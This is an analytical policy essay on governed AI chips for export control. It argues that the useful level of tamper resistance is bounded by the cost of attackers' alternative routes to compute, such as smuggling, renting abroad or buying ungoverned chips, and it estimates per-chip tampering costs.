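# How much tamper resistance do governed AI chips need when attackers have other ways to get compute?

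## What is a governed AI chip, and what would an attacker gain by breaking one?

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with a mechanism that reports or restricts where it runs, who uses it or what it computes. Researchers and some US lawmakers have proposed such mechanisms to enforce export controls, supervise domestic AI developers and perhaps one day verify a treaty. The chip's owner has physical access to it and may not want the mechanism, so the proposals usually include some protection against tampering, which means disabling or deceiving the mechanism by software or physical means. How strong that protection needs to be depends partly on engineering and partly on prices, because people who want to escape the mechanism have other ways to get computing power.

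Suppose a company has 1,000 governed chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The chips stop working if anyone moves them to China, but the company wants their computing power for a team in Shanghai. It could ship the chips to Shanghai and defeat the mechanism in each one, or leave them in Malaysia and let the team use them over the internet. It could also buy smuggled older chips that never had the mechanism, buy Chinese-made chips, or get by with less hardware by using better algorithms or copying the abilities of somebody else's model. If any of these alternatives meets the team's needs for less than tampering would cost, the company has no reason to tamper, and making the chips harder to tamper with would not stop it from using that alternative.

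### The chips and the export rules

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, although Nvidia has since released faster chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak on 16-bit numbers, but a single one is far too slow to train a large model. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the chip achieves 40% of its peak on a real workload (its utilisation), one H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform that many operations, and a cluster of 100,000 would need 29 days.

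Developers work at that scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses, referring to the generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By then, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. The chips also have to exchange data at high speed during training, so developers generally wire them together on a single site.

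Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats the standard argument for regulating AI through hardware, which is that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable: large clusters draw a lot of electricity, governments can refuse people the chips, and operations can be counted. Algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy than chips. Unlocking a single chip brings an attacker almost no closer to a frontier model, so the value of a tampering method depends on how much it costs to use on thousands of chips.

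The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the government tightened the rules to cover chips designed to fall just below the limits, and extended them to companies operating abroad but headquartered in China. The ban is not total, because President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a close relative of the H100, about a year ago, and the Commerce Department issues licences case by case. The department approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

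The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the October 2023 thresholds listed in Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the strictest category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (roughly, TPP per square millimetre of silicon) is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

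One H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the export threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 8,000 counts as half an H100-equivalent (H100e). The 16,000 figure is derived from TechCrunch's estimate, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. That is the threshold in a US rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese firms. The 1,000 chips in Malaysia, if they are H100s, total 16 million TPP, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s totals 1.6 billion.

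TPP is a crude measure of compute. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but much more memory, and it performs better on many workloads. TPP also measures peak speed, so two clusters with the same total TPP can differ considerably in useful output.

### What the mechanisms do, and which of them exist

Location verification establishes which country a chip is in. A server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. An operator can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look nearer. However, an attacker can try to extract the private key and have a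 computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shanghai. If this worked, the attacker would gain a chip that works in a forbidden country while the records show it somewhere else.

Usage licensing goes further, because the chip needs permission to run. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a regulator issues cryptographic keys that expire after a set amount of computation, and the owner must then get a new one. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. In another, by James Petrie, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each control an essential piece of logic and shut it down when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker who defeats the licence check can run the chip indefinitely without anyone's permission.

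Workload reporting leaves the chip running and produces a signed record of what the chip did. The simplest kind counts operations, so a regulator can tell whether a training run crossed a limit. More ambitious kinds would distinguish training from other work, or prove, without revealing the model, that a developer ran a certain safety test. An attacker who can falsify the record can hide a training run or make it look smaller.

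As of December 2026, only location verification is in commercial use, and only as software that the operator installs. Nvidia's product is called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the location feature before its release as building on the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimating a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The full service, which Nvidia now offers free to owners of its data-centre chips, also collects temperatures, power draw, errors and utilisation. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it checks cryptographically that the chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered, but it does not offer this check on the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

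The service began as voluntary but is becoming less so. Early in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in that region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. It also said that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to deploy it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing and that the service now covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about a ninth of the number of chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies in six months.

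None of this software can stop a chip from working. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the service cannot modify how its chips operate, and that the chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. An operator who wants to take enrolled chips to China can therefore remove the program without breaking any protection, and the chips will compute as before, though an auditor who asks where they are will not get a satisfactory answer. Tamper resistance starts to matter when failing to report has consequences, for example because a licence lapses or because the law requires a location report, as the proposed Chip Security Act would.

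The other two functions remain proposals. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and classes both hardware off-switches and on-chip counting of operations as still needing research and development. The H100 has internal counters for operations and memory traffic, but its makers built them for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. The utilisation figures in Fleet Intelligence show how busy a chip is, but not what it is training.

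Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose something much sturdier: a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules. They estimate that it would take one to four years to build this hardware into all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A licence check in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, could come sooner and might work on existing chips, but it would offer weaker protection against physical attack.

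### What counts as ungoverned

Ungoverned compute is computing power that an actor can use without the restriction or monitoring that a mechanism is meant to impose, so whether a chip supplies it depends on the mechanism. The chips in Malaysia pass every location check while they serve the team in Shanghai, because they are in Malaysia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's new requirement, that knowing where an accelerator is does not reveal who is using it.

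*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, where data centres were built to meet the demand.

A workload report would be harder to get around by renting. If the team in Shanghai trained a large model on the Malaysian chips, the report would show a large training run in Malaysia, but it might not show who the customer was. A regulator would still need the cloud company's records for that.

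| Source of compute | Location check | Usage licence | Workload report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed chip smuggled into China | Fails | Runs until the licence lapses | Shows the job, if the chip still has to report |
| Governed chip in Malaysia, rented to a user in China | Passes | Runs while the owner can renew | Shows the job, perhaps not the customer |
| Chip without a mechanism | No check | No licence | No report |

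How tampering compares with its alternatives depends largely on what the chip checks or reports. If it only checks its location, an attacker can rent compute abroad instead of breaking the chip. Renting works poorly as a substitute when the chip reliably reports its workload, because the attacker then has to find hardware that does not report at all.

### Resistance, evidence and the people on the other side

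Tamper resistance is the money, time and skill that successful tampering takes. Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find later. A bank safe has a lot of tamper resistance. The paper seal on a medicine bottle has almost none, but a torn seal shows that someone has opened the bottle.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verifying what someone has already done, as long as tampering with a large number of chips would be noticed. For promises about future use, they also want the enclosure to permanently disable the chip before an intruder can get around the rules, because attackers differ in how much they mind being caught. A covert adversary needs to look compliant and will avoid leaving evidence, but a broken seal won't deter an overt one that has stopped trying to look compliant. An inspector also has to reach the chip to see the evidence, which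 is difficult if the chip is hidden in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

Ansari sorts the possible attackers by what they can do. A commercial lab wants to save licensing costs or avoid reporting. It will mostly look for software weaknesses, such as firmware it can alter, errors in the licence check, and ways to disguise one kind of workload as another. It also has a legal address, customers and a supplier who can cut it off, so getting caught would do it serious harm.

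A covert, well-funded project in a country with lax authorities can also carry out some physical attacks. With commercially available equipment, it can recover secret keys from tiny variations in a chip's power use, or disrupt a licence check by briefly disturbing the voltage. Ansari expects such a group to be selective about its targets rather than process chips on an industrial scale.

A state has laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari doubts that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would put it in every chip of a production run. A state may also tamper openly, and few companies could do that and survive.

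The argument from scale is incomplete because some attacks don't require compromising every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a mechanism only limits how many chips may work together, a few compromised devices could carry training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A flaw in shared firmware would be worse for the defender, since an attacker who finds it on one chip can use it on every chip that runs that firmware.

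Ansari's standard for commercial labs and covert groups is that circumvention should cost more than compliance. The company with chips in Malaysia also has options besides complying and tampering, and some may be cheaper than both, so this standard may not be enough to determine how much tamper resistance its chips need.

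## Why would the next-cheapest route limit how much tamper resistance is useful?

Tampering with a governed chip is one of several routes, meaning ways to get ungoverned compute or a substitute for it. Hardening, the defender's spending to raise tamper resistance, makes tampering more expensive. Once another route is cheaper, further hardening has no effect on an attacker who cares only about cost, so the price of that route determines how much tamper resistance is useful.

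### The break-even tampering cost

The next-best route is the cheapest one left to an attacker who cannot tamper. An attacker who does tamper pays for the governed chip and then for the tampering, so tampering only makes sense if the two together cost less than the next-best route. This gives the break-even tampering cost per chip:

break-even tampering cost = full cost of the next-best route − full cost of the governed chip

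The full cost of a route includes hardware or rental fees, electricity, middlemen, staff time, delays and the expected loss from getting caught.

In an invented example, a company can lawfully buy governed chips but wants to use them for something the mechanism blocks. Over two years, a governed chip costs $30,000 per H100e, a smuggled chip without a mechanism costs $45,000, and rented compute in another country costs $60,000. Smuggling is the next-cheapest route, so the break-even is $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000.

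Suppose the company has $450 million to spend. If tampering were free, that would buy 15,000 H100e. If tampering costs $5,000 per chip, each H100e costs $35,000 and the company gets 12,857. If tampering costs $15,000, it gets 10,000, whether it tampers or smuggles. If tampering costs $150,000, it still gets 10,000, because it smuggles all of them. Raising the tampering cost from $5,000 can therefore deny this company at most 2,857 H100e, or 22% of what it would otherwise have had.

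An attacker may have a fixed target instead of a fixed budget. If the company needs 10,000 units, the same hardening raises its bill from $350 million to $450 million, but the company can still get all of them. A government might pay the extra $100 million.

The $15,000 break-even is a limit on the attacker's cost of tampering, and the defender's cost of raising it that high could be much lower or higher. A small design change might add thousands of dollars to the cost of tampering, while an expensive enclosure might add very little. The defender also pays to protect every chip, although most owners will never attack theirs. If raising the tampering cost from $5,000 to $15,000 added $100 to the price of each of a million chips, the defender would pay $100 million to keep 2,857 units from one attacker. That is about $35,000 per unit denied, more than the governed chip itself costs in this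 example. If the protection added only $10 per chip, the defender would pay $3,500 per unit denied. The defender may therefore reasonably stop well short of the break-even, and has no reason to go past it to stop this attacker.

The break-even is also easy to get wrong, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If the defender's estimate of the smuggling price is off by 10%, the break-even moves by $4,500, or 30%. The two costs have to be for the same amount of useful computation. If smuggled chips broke down so often that the company got only three-quarters of the work it expected, each useful unit of computation would cost $60,000 and the break-even would double to $30,000.

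The break-even point also differs between attackers. A company that won't put its data on somebody else's computers won't rent compute, and a company with a lot of American business has more to lose from smuggling. A defender who wants to stop several attackers can therefore find hardening useful up to the highest of their break-even points.

### The same problem on a map

Operations researchers have studied this sort of problem for decades as network interdiction, in which one side wants to cross a network and the other wants to make crossing harder. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) mentions a 1955 US Air Force study of the Soviet railway network, and describes the typical modern version as a network with a finite number of smuggling routes, where the smuggler takes the shortest one.

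Eitan Israeli and Kevin Wood gave this problem a standard mathematical form in 2002, which *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) restates. Each link *a* in the network has a cost c(a). The defender can add a delay d(a) to a link by spending r(a) from a total budget B. After the defender has chosen, the attacker takes the cheapest path. If x(a) is 1 for the links where the defender adds a delay and 0 for the others, the defender's problem is:

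maximise, over the choices x, the minimum over all paths of the sum of c(a) + d(a)·x(a) along the path, with total spending of at most B

The defender is trying to raise the cost of the attacker's cheapest route to compute. Once tampering costs as much as the next-cheapest route, further tamper resistance is wasted because it doesn't raise that minimum. Working out how best to raise the minimum is computationally hard for large networks, but anyone can compare half a dozen routes to compute in a spreadsheet.

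In a 1977 version by Fulkerson and Harding, the defender can divide the budget as finely as it likes, and the best plan leaves several paths tied for the cheapest. In the chip example, the defender would first raise the tampering cost to $15,000, which makes the tampering route as expensive as smuggling, at $45,000 per unit. To raise the attacker's cost further, the defender would have to make both routes more expensive. At $60,000, renting would cost the same as the other two, and the defender would then have to raise the cost of all three.

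These models assume that the defender knows the costs. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (2025) uses Israeli and Wood's problem to test a method for finding more than one solution. It points out that paths close to the cheapest are worth knowing about when the data are estimates, as they certainly are for smuggled chips. If renting might really cost $44,000 rather than $60,000, the defender should not treat smuggling as the only benchmark.

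Some versions of the problem also let the attacker change plans after seeing what the defender has done. An attacker who already owns governed chips is in a similar position. The purchase price has already been spent, so the relevant cost is the cost of running the chips plus the resale value given up by keeping them. If that came to only $10,000 per chip over two years, the break-even would be $35,000, well above the $15,000 for a new buyer.

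### When the cheapest route runs out

So far we have assumed the company could buy as many smuggled chips as it could afford. Now suppose smugglers can supply only 4,000. If tampering costs $30,000 per chip, the company spends $180 million on all 4,000 and has $270 million left. A tampered chip costs $60,000 in total, the same as rented compute, so the remaining money buys 4,500 units by either route. The company ends up with 8,500 units, compared with 10,000 if tampering cost $15,000.

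| Tampering cost per chip | H100e for $450 million, unlimited smuggling | H100e for $450 million, 4,000 smuggled chips at most |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| $5,000 | 12,857 | 12,857 |
| $15,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $20,000 | 10,000 | 9,400 |
| $30,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 |

With the cap, raising resistance above $15,000 is still useful up to $30,000, which is the cost of renting minus the cost of the governed chip. The right benchmark is the last route the attacker has to use to get enough compute, which may not be the cheapest.

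The break-even tampering cost therefore depends on how much the attacker wants to buy. A company with $150 million could buy 3,333 smuggled chips, which is below the cap, so its break-even stays at $15,000. If it had more than $180 million, it would reach the cap and its break-even would be $30,000. A few thousand chips are far too few to compete at the frontier, so regulators probably care most about attackers with the higher break-even. However, the extra hardening denies fewer units for each dollar it adds to the tampering cost. Raising that cost from $5,000 to $15,000 denies 2,857 units, while raising it from $15,000 to $30,000 denies another 1,500.

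A hard cap on the supply of smuggled chips is a simplification, because smugglers can usually find a few more for a buyer who pays more. If the price per chip rises from $45,000 to $60,000 as the company orders more, the defender should compare the cost of tampering to the cost of getting the last chip, because using the average price would understate the break-even.

Minimum-cost flow, a related model, can represent a limit on quantity, which Israeli and Wood's single path cannot. The attacker has to move a certain amount through a network in which each link has a capacity and a cost. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, prove that reducing a link's capacity is equivalent to raising the cost of part of it. Suppose smugglers could deliver 10,000 chips until customs officers closed some of their channels, leaving room for 4,000. This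 is equivalent to keeping 4,000 chips at the old price and raising the price of the other 6,000 to a level nobody would pay. The same comparison can therefore include both a shortage of smuggled chips and a higher price for them.

If renting were also capped, the benchmark would move to the next-cheapest route, and so on until the attacker ran out of routes or the next one cost more than the compute was worth to them. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models this decision for AI capabilities in general, with an actor weighing what a capability is worth against what it costs to acquire. If an H100e is worth $80,000 to the company over two years and every other route is exhausted, the company will pay up to $50,000 to tamper with a $30,000 chip.

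### Alternatives and steps

Security engineers often draw an attacker's options as an attack tree, with the goal at the top and the ways of achieving it branching out underneath. The attacker pays only for the cheapest branch when the branches are alternatives, but the costs add up when all of them are needed.

In the example, tampering and smuggling are alternatives because the company can lawfully own governed chips and the smuggled chips have no mechanism to tamper with. A company in Shanghai that is not allowed to buy the chips at all would have to do both if the only chips left on the black market were governed ones. It would have to smuggle the chips in and then tamper with them.

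*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how this would work with offline licensing, in which chips need regular permission to keep running. Under this proposal, stolen chips should soon stop working. A smuggler would have to submit false licence applications to the regulator to keep chips running, and if a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. A buyer who obtained smuggled chips would therefore still have to deceive the regulator or defeat the licence check.

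Suppose getting any chip into Shanghai adds $15,000 to its cost, so a smuggled governed chip costs $45,000 before tampering. If smuggled older chips without a mechanism are also available at $45,000, nobody has a reason to buy the governed ones, even if tampering costs almost nothing. Once the older chips run out, the next-best route is renting at $60,000, so the company will pay up to $15,000 per chip to tamper. This limit matches the earlier break-even only because of the numbers in the example.

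Making smuggling more expensive has opposite effects depending on whether smuggling is parallel to tampering or in series with it. If smuggling an ungoverned chip is the alternative to tampering, a $5,000 increase in its cost raises the break-even from $15,000 to $20,000. If the attacker has to smuggle the governed chip before tampering with it, the same increase lowers the break-even to $10,000, because the total cost of that path is now closer to the price of renting. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this for cheapest-path problems, showing that barriers can reinforce one another only when they are on parallel routes.

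Some routes also require defeating the same mechanism. If rented chips report workloads the same way purchased ones do, a company that wants to hide a training run has to defeat the reporting mechanism whether it rents or buys. The rental price then no longer limits how much tamper resistance is useful, because it doesn't include the cost of evading the reporting. The limit instead depends on the cost of using chips without the mechanism, such as older or Chinese ones.

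The same distinction applies inside a chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that a cyber defender normally has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. His design is meant to reverse this by putting thousands of licence-checking circuits in the chip, so that an attacker has to get past many of them without damaging it. That could make tampering extremely expensive, but an attacker who can also smuggle chips or rent compute still needs only one of these routes to work.

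### How secure do the proposals say chips should be?

The published proposals disagree about how much tamper resistance is enough, partly because they compare tampering with different things.

Ansari compares the cost of tampering with the cost of compliance, at least for commercial labs and covert groups. For states, his goal is instead that an attack should leave evidence. He models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating but cannot make it impossible. The comparison with compliance makes sense for a lab that could get a licence and is trying to save money. It is less helpful for an attacker who could never get one, for example because the law forbids what they want to do, since that attacker has no compliance cost to compare with.

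Petrie and Aarne's broader test is that the cost of circumvention should outweigh its benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". They ask policymakers to consider whether violations would be difficult and detectable enough to change the calculation. How strict the test is depends on what counts as a benefit. If it means everything the attacker could gain from the compute, which is worth $80,000 in the example, tampering with the $30,000 chip has to cost $50,000. But the company would turn to smuggling once tampering cost more than $15,000. An economist would count only the saving over the next-best route as the benefit, and the test then gives the same answer as the break-even formula.

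Both tests are really about one alternative among several. An attacker can comply, switch to another route or go without, and will stop tampering as soon as any of these becomes the better deal. If compliance adds $3,000 to the cost of a chip, the invented example gives these figures:

| What the attacker could do instead of tampering | Tampering cost above which this is the better deal | Who uses this comparison |
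|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules | $3,000 | Ansari, for labs and covert groups |
| Buy smuggled chips | $15,000 | Next-best-route argument |
| Rent abroad, once smuggled chips run out | $30,000 | Next-best-route argument |
| Go without | $50,000 | Petrie and Aarne, if benefits means total value |

Tamper resistance only needs to make tampering cost as much as the cheapest alternative open to the attacker. For a lab that can comply, that is $3,000.

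Other proposals start from the attacker's abilities. Petrie wants to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. He mainly considers a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project with hardware expertise. His more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. A budget of $1 billion would allow the group to spend $100,000 on unlocking each of 10,000 chips. But at the example's prices, the group could instead buy 22,222 smuggled chips with the same $1 billion. If smugglers could supply that many, raising the cost of unlocking a chip from $15,000 to $100,000 would not reduce the amount of compute the group could get.

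O'Gara and colleagues also want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the standard depend on where the chips are going. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would have stronger protection, making visits less necessary. These settings differ by how hostile the attacker is, but chips held by two equally hostile companies can need very different amounts of tamper resistance if only one of the companies can easily rent compute abroad.

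*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a lower standard. It describes firmware controls as "not intended to achieve perfect security" and predicts that unauthorised use will become more difficult and costly as newer chips replace old ones. A RAND report on hardware mechanisms, which Ansari quotes, similarly says that the H100's existing protections make circumvention somewhat more expensive but don't prevent it. It also warns that these protections don't secure the chip's own operation against physical attack.

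It is uncertain whether anyone could meet the strictest standards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and notes that it would also have to be affordable and suit the unusual demands of AI hardware. This uncertainty matters less if the break-even is $15,000, because the defender does not need a chip that a state's best laboratory cannot open.

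Another way to deal with physical tampering is to rent out chips instead of selling them. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a CNAS commentary by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, argues that selling chips outright reduces America's lead in AI for little benefit. A customer who only rents cannot open the chip, so renting removes most of the need for physical protection against that customer. Renting is also one of the attacker's other ways to get compute, and the defender can supervise it as long as the data centre's owner cooperates.

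None of these standards sets tamper resistance by subtracting the cost of a governed chip from the cost of the next-best route. Sytsma comes closest to this economic reasoning, but he compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, and he does not use that comparison to decide how strong a chip's protection should be. The next-best-route argument applies an established result about networks to a question that the chip proposals have mostly answered in other ways.

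The argument is strongest for export controls that leave plenty of ungoverned compute on the market, because a determined buyer can buy that instead. Much more hardening could be useful under a treaty that applied the same mechanism to nearly all advanced chips, because a state that wanted to cheat would have few other sources of compute. The standards written for state attackers would then be easier to justify.

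## What does tampering cost per chip?

The break-even tells a defender how expensive tampering should be, but not how expensive it already is. That depends on how many chips the attacker wants, because tampering has two kinds of cost. Specialists first have to find a method that works, using laboratory equipment and sample chips, and then someone has to apply it to each chip. If finding the method costs F, applying it costs m per chip, and the attacker wants Q chips:

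tampering cost per chip = F/Q + m

European smartcard evaluators already make this distinction. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls devising an attack and showing that it works "identification", and repeating it on another card "exploitation". Evaluators give each stage points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it needs. Devising an attack in one to four weeks earns 3 points, and so does repeating it in an hour to a day. If the first attacker finds a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack earns no points, because the next attacker can use the key. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* makes the same distinction for larger devices in protective boxes.

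Both guides add the two scores. A product that is hard to break the first time can therefore get the same total as one that is hard to break repeatedly, but the two are very different for somebody who wants to unlock 100,000 AI chips.

### How the number of chips changes the price

Nobody seems to have published a measured value of F for an AI accelerator. A convenient figure is $1 billion, which Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches assumes as the resources of its main attacker, a secret project. This is not an estimate of what finding a tampering method would cost. In Petrie's harder case, the attacker is a state that may have helped design or make the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

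If finding a method did cost $1 billion, that would be $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $10,000 per chip for 100,000. With m at zero, the cost per chip would fall to the earlier example's break-even of $15,000 at about 66,700 chips. Including the $30,000 price of each governed chip, the attacker would then spend $3 billion in total, the same as for smuggling that many chips.

The table shows how many chips an attacker would have to unlock before tampering became as cheap as the $15,000 break-even.

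| Cost of finding a method (F) | m = $0 | m = $5,000 | m = $10,000 | m = $15,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 667 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Never |
| $100 million | 6,667 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Never |
| $1 billion | 66,667 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Never |

The company with $450 million to spend could not pay a fixed cost of $1 billion, but someone else might find the method and sell it, or run a workshop that unlocks other people's chips for a fee. Q would then be the total number of chips across all the customers. ENISA's guide assumes that the first attacker writes complete instructions and a different attacker follows them. It calls this the worst case, because rival criminal groups may not want to share the instructions. A state that had paid for a method could give it to every company in the country.

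Inspections can raise the cost per chip by limiting Q, the number of chips tampered with. Petrie and Aarne point out that a domestic developer facing random inspections could physically tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost, unless the tampering was hard to detect. If that limit were 100 chips, even a $10 million method would cost $100,000 per chip.

### Software flaws

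A flaw in software or firmware may be cheap or expensive to find, but m is close to zero because the attacker can run the same program on every chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use a flaw in their proposed mechanism's logic across its entire fleet.

The defender can often repair this kind of flaw with an update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists patches as the main remedy for software, along with revoking the cryptographic keys of affected devices. For a hardware flaw, the options are to revoke keys, stop relying on the vulnerable chips, or verify compliance another way. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report of the same problem in a games console, a hardware flaw that its discoverer says nobody can patch.

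A repair also shortens the time over which the attacker can recover the fixed cost, F. Suppose an attacker spends $100 million to find a flaw and uses it on 10,000 chips, which is $10,000 per chip. If the attacker planned to use the chips for two years but an update closes the flaw after six months, the attacker gets a quarter of the expected computing time. The fixed cost of two years of computing on one chip then rises to $40,000.

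An update can repair the licence check only if it reaches the chip. An attacker who has already disabled the check can keep the chips offline and never install the update, so the repair mainly protects chips that nobody has attacked yet. Revoking a chip's key stops it from producing a location report that the regulator will accept, but the chip will go on computing if it has stopped checking for permission.

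### Physical work and damaged chips

Physical tampering has to be done chip by chip, which raises m, but not necessarily enough. If a technician costs $100,000 a year, a week of work costs about $1,900, and $15,000 buys nearly eight weeks. Slow, fiddly work alone would therefore not deter an attacker who could hire enough people. Petrie and Aarne think a state openly breaking a treaty might put thousands of technical experts on the problem.

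Equipment can be a tighter limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the job needs a $5 million machine that lasts five years and handles one chip a day. The machine then adds about $2,700 per chip. At one chip a week, it adds about $19,200, and unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would take about 192 machines. The example shows why Petrie and Aarne say the scale of a physical attack depends on the success rate and the supply of equipment, as well as on the time and cost of each modification.

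The success rate matters so much because AI chips are expensive. A failed attempt may destroy a $30,000 chip, and a chip that survives may run more slowly or start work months late. If c is the cost of a governed chip, w is the labour and equipment for one attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and u is the share of a normal chip's useful output that a tampered chip delivers, then:

m = (c + w)/(s × u) − c

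If a chip costs $30,000, each attempt takes $2,000 of labour, and one chip in five is ruined, each success costs $40,000, so m is $10,000. If the surviving chips run at 90% of normal performance, m rises to $14,400. If the work also takes three months out of a chip's two useful years, m reaches $20,800. Labour is still only $2,000 per attempt, but the equivalent of one normal chip now costs $50,800 through tampering, compared with $45,000 through smuggling, even if the tampering method was free.

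This calculation treats the full $30,000 as lost when a chip fails, which slightly overstates the loss, since nobody pays to run a dead chip and some of its parts may be worth reselling. If a failed attempt left the chip intact, the attacker would lose only the $2,000 and could try again, so the defender benefits greatly from a design that makes failed attempts ruin the chip.

### How good is the evidence?

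There is little evidence on what tampering actually costs, and most of it comes from other kinds of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Much of the research concerns smartcards and microcontrollers, which draw very little power, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and needs an enclosure that releases the heat but still keeps attackers out. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems in verifying AI agreements were receiving little or no work. Many of the security experts they interviewed said these scenarios differed from the threats they usually considered.

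Protected cryptographic devices are one of the closer comparisons to governed AI chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS-140 standard in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so it is hard to say what an attack would cost or whether a state has already broken one of the four.

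Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, is an even closer comparison to governed AI chips. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, but a demonstration on one machine is weak evidence of what it would cost to unlock thousands of chips.

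Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale, even for a state, but he gives no cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, which is some evidence against him. Rearranging components on a board, as those workshops did, is much easier than altering circuits inside a chip, but their work shows that people will physically modify hardware on an industrial scale when it is valuable enough for AI. Ansari's claim is plausible for attacks that need a specialised laboratory for every chip, but much less so for attacks that a trained technician could repeat at a bench.

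It is also unclear whether costs are rising or falling. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to inspect and alter chips are becoming cheaper, while smaller features and more layers of wiring make the relevant circuits harder to find and reach. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI coding tools may help designers find vulnerabilities. Attackers could use the same tools, which would reduce F, especially for attacks that exploit software flaws.

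The evidence is so poor that a defender should probably work with ranges. Raising F from $10 million to $1 billion multiplies the number of chips needed to break even by 100, but F makes no difference if m is above $15,000.

### Why work on every chip matters

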